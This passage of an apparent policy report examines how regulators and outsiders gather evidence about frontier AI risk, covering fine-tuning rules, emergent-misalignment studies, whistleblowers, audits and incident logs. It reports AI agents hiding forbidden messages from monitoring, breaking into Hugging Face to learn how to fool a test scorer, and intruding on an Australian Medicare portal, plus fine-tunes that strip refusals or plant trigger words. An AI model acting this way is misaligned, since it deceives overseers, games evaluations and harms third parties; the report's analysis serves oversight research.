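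The technical argument for the line is weaker. The guidelines justify it partly because an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk, which suggests that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a 2025 study for the Commission's own research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues write that they know of no technique that limits in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

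The guideline also compares the compute used for each modification with that used for the original model. If three companies in turn each added 30% of the original compute, the final model would have been trained with 90% more compute than the original, but under a literal reading of the test, none of the companies would be a provider.

According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), responsibility for compliance implicitly stays with the original provider when a modification falls below the threshold, even if that provider had no part in the change. Orrick sees an exception when a company sells the modified model under its own name or trademark. Many companies do this, so the exception could cover far more modifiers than the Commission's phrase "exceptional circumstances" suggests. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes some of the remaining uncertainty to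 the guidelines, which do not clearly define an AI model. This leaves doubt about whether certain modified models are regulated at all. For hosted fine-tuning, the Commission treats control of the weights as an important sign of who made the modification. That points to the original provider, which also has the logs.

Regulators could look at changes in behaviour instead. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest comparing either the original and modified models' scores across a range of abilities or their answers to individual questions. Comparing answers can reveal changes that comparing scores misses. If both models answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, their scores are identical, but they might fail on entirely different questions and so differ on 400. The researchers leave policymakers to decide how large a difference makes a new model.

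*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) proposes combining a compute threshold with a review of whether a modification introduces or increases risks. It also proposes that the original provider keep a copy of the unmodified model, so that investigators can run the same test on both versions and see whether a fault came from the original model or the modification. This is easy with open weights, because anyone can keep a copy.

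### Small fine-tunes with broad effects

In early 2025, researchers found that training a model to do one bad thing could make it behave badly in general, an effect they call emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and later ones. In the original, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the assistant did not mention. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it asserted that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman.

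On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The choice of questions exaggerates the effect somewhat. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that GPT-4o's rate was 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

The same insecure code did not make the model broadly misaligned when the users in the training examples had asked for it, say for teaching, so Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters. They also found that the misaligned models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a company that checked only for those refusals could miss the problem. Some fine-tuned models misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular word, which would be even harder to detect.

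To test how general the effect is, Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two became consistently more misaligned in both training runs. These two have more than 200 billion parameters each, and across the models the effect grew with size (correlation of 0.67).

The effect also depends on the training data, so smaller models are not necessarily safe. Schreiber and Goldstein cite results for one 32-billion-parameter model that gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but gave them about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to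 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty reduced the rate to between 21% and 24%.

Researchers disagree about whether modifiers can easily avoid the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that the models learned most of the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs with a significant effect, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task performance; in the other two, it kept 75% and 87%. Betley and colleagues had concluded from a 32-billion-parameter model that learning the task and becoming misaligned were too closely linked for early stopping to work. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several training schedules for one task and did not find a strong run that learned it as well while staying better aligned.

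These results conflict less than they appear to, because they differ largely over how much skill a model loses when training stops early. Early stopping seems worth doing, but a modifier has to test for misalignment to know when to stop. Schreiber and Goldstein also use "safe" to mean only that 720 answers showed no statistically significant difference. When they gave adversarial prompts to one of their early-stopped models, it still behaved much like the fully trained version.

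*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that a single misalignment rate does not show in what way a model is misaligned. Its benchmark measures changes in eight kinds of behaviour and compares each fine-tune with a harmless one. Researchers do not yet know why such narrow training affects behaviour so widely.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment by Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning increased harmful responses by 6.51% in models that use all their parameters for every token. They also cite evidence that distillation can pass misalignment from a teacher model to a student model. Hammoud and colleagues found in a 2024 paper, subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, that merging models can spread misalignment too.

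A model that praises dictators in a chat window is not close to being a catastrophic risk, and most of these experiments measured what models wrote, not what they did with real tools. The loss of refusals is closer to the risks the state laws address. If the original model can help with a biological weapon and its refusals were the main protection, a cheap fine-tune can remove that protection without adding new capabilities. A developer's assessment of an open-weight model should therefore start from what the model can do without its refusals.

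### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI tried this before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, played the part of a capable attacker and fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They used reinforcement learning and gave the model web browsing for the biology tasks. They then compared these versions with other models:

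- Against closed models, the altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's own o3, which was itself below the company's "High" level of capability in both areas.
- Against open-weight models, it may have been slightly better at biology but did not substantially advance the frontier.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger model had not reached "High". Another open-weight model already scored at or near the larger model's level on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

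This study is much better evidence than a test of the model with its refusals intact. OpenAI probably has better training software than most attackers, so its failure to reach "High" is some evidence that most attackers would fail too. But attackers can keep trying for years with newer methods and data, while OpenAI had to stop before the release date. The study also covered only two dangers and did not look for the broad changes in behaviour that Betley and colleagues found.

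If each developer may release a model that is only slightly more dangerous than the open-weight models already available, every release raises the baseline for the next. Comparing a new model with existing ones helps to estimate how much danger its release adds, but a regulator would also need a fixed limit on how dangerous a released model can be.

OpenAI might not have to repeat the exercise for a similar model today. It reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours, which at 40% efficiency is about 3×10²⁴ operations, below both the American and European thresholds. European rules also exempt providers of open-source models without systemic risk from some of the documentation that other providers must keep.

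For larger models, the European Code comes closest to requiring a worst-case test, with its rule that signatories match the resources of likely misusers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests that governments could require original developers to test whether modifications would increase risk and to act on what they find. It also considers vetting customers before they fine-tune a model and limiting the compute they may use. Vetting could work on a hosted service, but a compute limit would have to be impractically low to stop a $5 fine-tune. Neither measure works once the weights are public.

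### What hosting sites record

Most public derivatives are on a few websites, but there are too many for any transparency regime to require a report on each. Hugging Face had more than two million models by late 2025, and a large share were altered copies of other models. In April 2025, Alibaba said people had downloaded its Qwen models over 300 million times and made more than 100,000 derivatives of them.

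The sites' records are a partial substitute. A model's Hugging Face page shows how many times it was downloaded in the past month and can list the model it was built from. The site uses these listings to build a family tree of fine-tunes, adapters, merges and compressed copies. If testers find a dangerous flaw in one model, they can use the tree to look for that model's descendants and check the most downloaded ones first.

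However, uploaders name the parent model themselves and may omit it or get it wrong. Researchers can sometimes correct this by comparing the models' weights, since light fine-tuning changes them very little. This comparison can't identify the parent of a distilled model that was trained from scratch.

Download counts show only roughly how much a model is used. A company that starts 100 servers a day and downloads the model to each one adds about 3,000 downloads a month, while another company might download it once and serve a million people. The counts also exclude private copies and derivatives that their makers never upload, and someone planning an attack has good reason to keep a derivative private.

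Hacker and Holweg propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications. Hosting sites already have much of the information it would need, so governments could start by asking them for regular statistics on the most downloaded derivatives, the models they were made from, and which derivatives are advertised as no longer refusing requests. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who uploads their own model is its provider and the hosting site is not, so requiring sites to report these statistics would need a different legal basis.

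### Chinese models and government tests

The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Developers around the world build on these models. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B became consistently misaligned, probably because they were among the largest models in the study.

The transparency laws reveal little about open-weight models like DeepSeek V3.1. DeepSeek trained its base, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters. That took about 3.3×10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the state threshold and a third of the European one. Newer models may well be larger, but the states would still struggle to enforce their laws against a foreign developer. The EU has more leverage over models sold in Europe. But if a developer clearly excludes that market, whoever builds the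 model into a product there counts as the provider, and may know very little about how the developer trained it. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the EU rules.

Governments can test these models without waiting for a report. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. When CAISI used a common method to bypass refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

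That comparison is useful to a business choosing a model for its customers, but less useful for judging catastrophic risk, because an attacker can fine-tune the refusals out of any open-weight model, American or Chinese. Governments would learn more by fine-tuning the strongest open-weight models to be as dangerous as possible and measuring the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They would have to keep the altered models secure and some of the findings secret. CAISI is also part of a government that wants American companies to win, but sceptics can download the same weights and repeat the tests it describes.

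### Sampling the derivatives

Nobody can test 100,000 derivatives thoroughly, but a sample can show how common a problem is. If 15 of 300 randomly chosen derivatives have become broadly misaligned, the true share is probably between about 3% and 8%, or 3,000 to 8,000 derivatives. At an assumed $200 each for computing and grading, the study would cost $60,000. Choosing models in proportion to their downloads would instead estimate the share of downloads affected, which is closer to the risk for users.

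Testers could run the same questions on each derivative they choose, its parent model, and a harmless fine-tune of the parent. Without that comparison, they might blame whoever modified the model for a fault the parent already had. The tests would still miss models that misbehave only after a secret trigger word, and they would not cover private copies.

Open weights make all of this testing possible. Schreiber and Goldstein could examine 12 open-weight models at every stage of fine-tuning, but could not access the intermediate versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI could run its biology tests on competitors' open-weight models without asking permission. Outsiders can also study a model's internal activity and keep testing the same version for years, whereas a company can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time. The public may have better evidence about an open-weight model of modest size than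 about a much larger closed model with all the reports the law requires.

Outsiders who test an open-weight model can't see the developer's training data or unpublished test results, and they can start only once the weights are public. If they find a dangerous capability in a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can restrict access the same day. If the model is open-weight, a hosting site can delete its page, but everyone who has already downloaded the model keeps a working copy.

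## Evidence from people with access: employees, auditors and government testers

Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but if a model runs only on its developer's servers, most evidence beyond the company's own reports has to come from employees or people the company lets in. Employees see the most but risk their jobs by talking. Auditors and outside investigators see what their agreement with the company allows. Government testers can sometimes demand access, although in Britain and the United States they too mostly depend on the company's consent.

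### Whom California protects

An employee may know that managers cut a safety test short, that a new model has been running in-house for months, or that nobody followed up on an alarm. The company might never have to report any of this. SB 53 tries to bring such information out by protecting staff who pass it on. Its whistleblower provisions make up a little under a quarter of the bill's text, according to Ganz and Koch in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*.

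How much protection people get depends on their job. The strongest rights belong to "covered employees", who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that this could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team; a court may have to decide which.

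| Who reports | Protection when reporting a breach of SB 53 | Protection when reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Access to an anonymous internal channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Covered employee** | Yes | Yes | Yes, at large developers |
| **Other employee** | Yes | No | Unclear |
| **Contractor** | No | No | No |
| **Outside evaluator** | No | No | No |

Earlier versions of the bill included contractors, but legislators removed them, according to a California Assembly analysis. This matters because AI companies often use contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses. A contractor who works full-time for one company might still persuade a court to count them as an employee.

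Covered employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, according to the law's text on FindLaw. Journalists are not on the list, and LawAI notes that the Act doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. The public will mostly have to rely on the anonymised, aggregated information about these reports that the attorney general must publish every year from 2027.

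A covered employee can report concerns about a model of any size, but if no law has been broken, they need reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently be too small to qualify, and worries that employees who can't calculate the likely harm will stay silent.

An OpenAI engineer who saw agents leaving each other forbidden messages in late May 2026 would have struggled to argue then that the messages threatened more than 50 lives. The engineer might have had a better case by treating them as deception of OpenAI's monitoring, waiting until the company's 15 days to report an incident had passed, and then reporting its silence as a breach of the Act. Any employee, covered or not, could have done that, and the law protects a reasonable belief even if it turns out to be wrong.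 But there was less evidence of deception in May than by August, so the engineer would have taken a risk on how a court would read an untested clause.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once they show that their report contributed to the employer's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. The court can order the company to stop and to pay the employee's legal fees. The state's fine is at most $10,000 per violation, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

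Large developers must also run the anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Directors may learn things that executives would have preferred to leave out. But LawAI notes that the Act doesn't explicitly bar a company from trying to identify who made a report. This may be easy if only a dozen people worked on the test in question.

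LawAI also doubts that a report will lead to much action. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change course.

### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's final RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's general labour law still protects employees, and LawAI describes it as broader than California's. It covers contractors and protects reports of a serious danger to even one person. A contractor who tests models in New York may therefore be better protected than one in San Francisco, despite California's special chapter on AI.

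In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an online channel where people can report breaches of the AI Act anonymously and receive replies. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches. It covers employees, contractors, former staff and relatives who might suffer retaliation, and in some circumstances it protects people who go public. However, most people who build frontier models work in the United States under American contracts, and it is doubtful that the directive could do much for an engineer dismissed by a Californian employer.

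The channel could still help officials who don't know which internal models to ask about. A message with a model's code name and the date staff began using it would be enough for them to start asking.

A draft federal law from June 2026 included whistleblower protections taken from earlier bipartisan bills, but it could also have overridden all three state frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would help employees less directly, by counting loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. This would widen the company's duty to report, so its silence would more often be a breach that an employee could safely report.

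### What departing staff can reveal

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit too and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, Digital Market Reports wrote that month.

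Robinson's departure is especially relevant because few people know better what a company leaves out of its system cards. But an outsider can't check whether a culture is broken, and Robinson and OpenAI could both be describing the same company accurately. Settling the question would require someone to publish drafts, test results or internal messages, and a former employee who did so could be sued over trade secrets or a confidentiality agreement. Either researcher could have given the authorities details in confidence without the public knowing.

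A public resignation is still some evidence. Suppose a senior safety researcher resigns in protest in 30% of years at a badly run company and in 10% of years at a well-run one. One such resignation triples the odds that the company is badly run, so an observer who had put the chance at 20% should raise it to about 43%. The observer would not know which model or decision was at fault. By September, according to Mission Local, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development. The letter likewise shows how widespread the worry is, but not what each signatory has seen.

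Resigning also ends a person's access, so their knowledge of the company's models becomes more outdated with each release. An employee who stays and uses a protected channel can report again three months later.

### An investigation on agreed terms

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They worked on seven agreed questions, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add.

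OpenAI set the period that the investigators examined, from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the forbidden messages that staff had seen in May, and the week after 13 July in which the agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure. The limits on what the investigators would assess excluded more than the dates did. They had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, its investigation or its planned fixes, even for events within the period, such as the alert of 27 June. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had said almost nothing about OpenAI's organisational failures.

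A day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI, METR described the conditions a fuller investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises those conditions, which differ considerably from what the investigators got.

| | What METR and Redwood had | What METR wants for a full investigation |
|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Six days on site | Possibly weeks or months |
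| **Models** | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind most of the attack | All the models involved, to reproduce the behaviour |
| **Records** | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board | Complete transcripts or environments for the relevant incidents |
| **Staff** | Conversations with nine researchers | Interviews with staff |
| **Causes** | Outside the agreed questions | Training runs that reinforced the behaviour, and whether the fixes address them |

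OpenAI said it had also cut its own researchers off from the internal model, so the restriction wasn't aimed at outsiders. It still meant nobody could check whether the model would do the same thing again.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR usefully negotiated for a statement at the front of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important that was not noted in the text. Other investigators could easily do the same, and readers can judge a redacted report much better if they know whether its authors think the redactions matter.

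The investigators took no fee, but they used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI, or roughly $22,000 per investigator per day on site. There were over a thousand very long transcripts, too many for them to read themselves, so they used the computing to have GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do much of the reading. METR found no sign that Sol had deliberately misreported the transcripts but was not confident it would have noticed if Sol had.

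METR also depends on good relations with AI companies, and its staff worried that a harsh report would discourage other developers from inviting outsiders. They write that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who needs the company's permission to return faces the same pressure, which most would not disclose.

Even so, the study revealed things the public would probably not have learned otherwise. METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents already had a way to produce answers to their test and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The study thus corrected the common belief that they were trying to steal the answers. The investigators also gained access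 to more evidence as they worked. They began with about 285 transcripts, pointed out in a draft what these could not show, and then received a set of 1,196. METR later reviewed how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and reported gaps in October 2026.

An investigation like this is best suited to an incident that the company has already admitted. It can show what a model did and what it wrote while doing it, even if the model was only used internally. To find out what managers knew in May, an investigator would need access that OpenAI could not limit.

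### Auditors whom the companies hire

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the signatories of the White House Accord, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the other dates. By the same day, each company must form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

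The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the standards exist. They have no deadline for finishing, and the pledges are voluntary. A company could hire a reputable firm on 30 December, give it a narrow task and keep the findings private without missing a deadline. The accord may still produce good audits, depending on contracts the public has not seen.

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but they will test a company only against its own framework. Auditors are well placed to compare a quarterly summary with the records behind it. They are less likely to discover a dangerous tendency that the framework does not mention.

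The laboratory also pays for its own audit, which can give the auditor a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning more from advising it than from auditing it. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to a Politico story relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This would prevent the crudest kind of bribe, but a laboratory could still choose a more lenient evaluator the next year. A regulator could prevent that by assigning the evaluators and paying them from a levy on all developers.

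The same bill would require evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. An evaluator that found the danger in the first week of a three-month assessment could therefore wait until the end to report it. It would be better to count the 72 hours from the discovery.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, describes another safeguard in the FRONTIER Act. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on whether AI auditors were still independent of the industry. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups asked Senate leaders for mandatory, independent audits, because companies decide how much voluntary transparency reveals.

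Auditors would also benefit from some of the protections that employees have. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation firms from retaliation, even for helping a government investigation. A developer could stop hiring an evaluator that spoke to the attorney general, and other evaluators would see the risk of doing the same.

### What government testers can reach

Government testers don't depend on fees from the developer, and some of them can handle classified information about weapons that a private auditor may not see. Their access varies widely.

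| Tester | Basis for access | Internal-only models | Power over the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK AI Security Institute** | Agreement with the developer | If the developer offers them | None |
| **US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)** | Agreement with the developer | If the developer offers them | None of its own |
| **EU AI Office** | AI Act | Only if the Act covers them | Can require changes and impose fines |
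| **Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act draft** | Federal law, if Congress passes it | Yes, before internal deployment | Commerce Secretary could block the model |

The UK institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with some safety filters off, which shows how much access a company may agree to give, although the researchers could not see training records. The model attacked strangers during those tests, so government testing has its own risks.

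CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials said the partnerships built on Biden-era agreements, which the Trump administration had renegotiated, The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reported. CAISI describes the work as "pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research". These evaluations take place before customers could test a model themselves, but a company that never plans to release a model has no obvious point at which to offer it for testing.

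The public also can't see what CAISI's colleagues in government are testing for. In August, the White House went through its framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' concern that the secrecy could give those companies a head start. Some secrecy is justified, since a published test for bioweapons knowledge would partly explain how to make the weapons, and developers could train their models on it. The government could still publish which dangers it tests for, how many models it has tested and how many caused concern.

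The EU AI Office has the strongest powers in force. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through an interface or to the source code. It doesn't need the company's permission to test a model again. For a model on the European market, it could rerun a developer's tests months after release, when better agent software has made the model more capable. It is unclear whether the Office can do the same with a model used only inside the company, because the Act's scope is still disputed. The Office must also protect trade secrets, so the public may learn that it has acted but not what it found.

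### Evaluators who stay

On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy, the Republican among them, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the later discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Two rival bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would leave the testing to independent organisations.

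The closest precedent is the use of resident inspectors at nuclear plants, which Kwon and Casper contrast with AI oversight. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally stationed two or more inspectors at most American plants. They walk around, attend meetings and notice if a pump is off when it should be running.

A resident evaluator at an AI company could do something similar with a list of running models and a view of how the company divides up its computing power. The evaluator would notice a new training run on 25,000 chips within days, so the government would know about an internal-only model long before anyone had to report it. Quarterly summaries and visiting auditors don't provide such early notice.

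The comparison is imperfect. A reactor's design hardly changes from year to year, and its operating limits are written down, so an inspector can tell when the operator exceeds them. An AI company may start hundreds of experiments in a day, and nobody has agreed on limits for most of the possible results. A resident evaluator would have to choose what to look at and would probably need AI tools to read the logs, which would raise the same doubts that METR had about such tools.

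Nuclear regulators also worry that inspectors will grow too close to the people they inspect, and have traditionally moved them to another plant after at most seven years. Rotation is harder in AI because an evaluator who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic brings a good idea of how OpenAI trains its models. Keeping each evaluator at one company protects its secrets better but makes friendships and job offers more likely. A long ban on working for any AI developer afterwards would reduce the risk from job offers, but it would also put off many of the best candidates.

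Security is easier to manage when evaluators work inside the company. They could use the company's own machines, as METR's team did, so that weights and transcripts never leave the premises, which would be safer than sending them to a government office. Each evaluator would still be one more person with access, and the company would reasonably expect thorough background checks.

The programme would be cheap. Fifteen evaluators at each of the six Accord companies, 90 in all, would cost $45 million a year at an assumed $500,000 each for pay, checks and computing. That is about a third of the $140 million estimated earlier for a single run of 10²⁶ operations. Finding 90 suitable people would be much harder, because the ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 and AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. In one small example, by the time the Carnegie report by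 Singer, Ziosi and colleagues appeared, one of its writers had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

Independent organisations like those MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on can pay more and start sooner, which is a good argument for them. The most practical arrangement may be to have a few residents who know what the company is running and can call in outside specialists for the long tests.

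Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem. If METR's trend holds, the tasks that the best agents can complete would become about 18 times as long in that time. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately have emergency powers to halt a model, but for those 18 months there would be no residents to identify which model to halt.

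Until Congress acts, prosecutors may have the best chance of any officials of learning what OpenAI's managers knew in May. Mission Local reports that members of Congress have asked the company for key records with little success. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation and can subpoena emails and question staff under oath. He announced the investigation after Hugging Face and OpenAI had both made the attack public.

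## Evidence gathered without the developer's help

A company that receives a subpoena still decides which files to hand over, at least until a court orders it to produce more. But training and using AI models also leaves traces that developers don't control. A server may log an agent's entry, a victim may talk to a reporter, and a large training run uses as much electricity as a town.

### Logs kept by the victims

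Most servers record when each request arrived, the network address and account it came from, and what it opened. A victim can use these records to work out what an intruder took. Hugging Face found that the agents that broke into its systems in July 2026 accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

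Logs rarely identify the model, though. An agent with a stolen password and a rented server looks much like a human intruder with the same tools. Even if the speed of the requests shows that the intruder is a machine, the victim can't tell who trained the model, how large it is or whether its developer has released it. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but didn't know whose agent it was.

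Many victims never notice an intrusion. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a portal run by Services Australia, which administers the country's Medicare system. The agent needed no password because it had found a way to make the server run its instructions through the public reporting interface. The dates below come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws mainly on the Guardian and TechCrunch.

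| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **18 June** | The agent gets into the portal |
| **Mid-August** | OpenAI finds the access while reviewing older training and tests |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia |
| **11 September** | Staff read the email |
| **15 September** | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
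| **22 September** | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. But of the 84 days between the breach and the email, apparently neither side knew about the breach for about the first eight weeks, and OpenAI was silent for less than a month. In November, Albanese announced an AI safety regulator that will require companies to report incidents quickly. That should shorten the delay between finding a breach and reporting it, but it can't shorten the time taken to find one unless developers are also required to look.

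The two organisations that Anthropic's models had entered by July hadn't noticed either, so only one of these four victims, Hugging Face, detected the intrusion. The true share of unnoticed intrusions is probably higher, because nobody can count the ones that both the developer and the victim missed.

Epidemiologists estimate such missing cases by comparing two incomplete lists. If developers find n₁ intrusions, victims report n₂, and m appear on both lists, the total is roughly:

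N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose developers find 80 intrusions and victims report 12, of which 8 are also on the developers' list. The victims noticed a tenth of the developers' 80, so their 12 are probably about a tenth of all intrusions, which would make the total 120. The two lists together contain 84, so both groups missed about 36. This estimate assumes that the two groups notice intrusions independently. But clumsy intrusions are easier for both to spot, so the true total would probably be above 120.

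Someone needs both lists to make this comparison. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) could build part of the victims' list, because members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same confidential portal as developers. Cal OES's web page for the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, doesn't give the number of reports received.

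A single report from the public is weak evidence. Someone whose bank account has been emptied may blame a frontier AI when the theft was carried out by a person or by a small model that anyone can download. If five unrelated companies reported visits from the same network address on the same night, officials could ask each large developer whether it had been using that address. But the legal definition of an incident is so narrow that a company might reasonably conclude it had nothing to report if an agent entered its systems without causing much damage.

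### What incident databases count

Public databases also collect accounts of harm, mostly from the news. Contributors send stories to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide which to include. They added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, bringing the numbering to 1,618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to sort news stories, and listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm.

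The OECD's total is almost 12 times as high, largely because it counts a much wider range of news stories. Its entries for 10 November include Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts and a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. The OECD can also count one incident several times, because its software groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a month later may become a second entry (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*).

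When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, earlier in 2026, the OECD's total was 14,530. It has grown by 30% since then, but that doesn't show that AI has become more dangerous. The number of reported incidents, R, depends on three things:

R = E × h × q

Here E is how much people use AI, h is the rate of harm per use, and q is the chance that a harm ends up in the database. If use grew by 50% while q halved, new reports would fall by 25% even though each use was as dangerous as before.

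*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI raises the number of incident reports, while journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. It guesses that underreporting is by far the larger effect. A company's own figures have a different bias, because the company finds more incidents when it looks harder.

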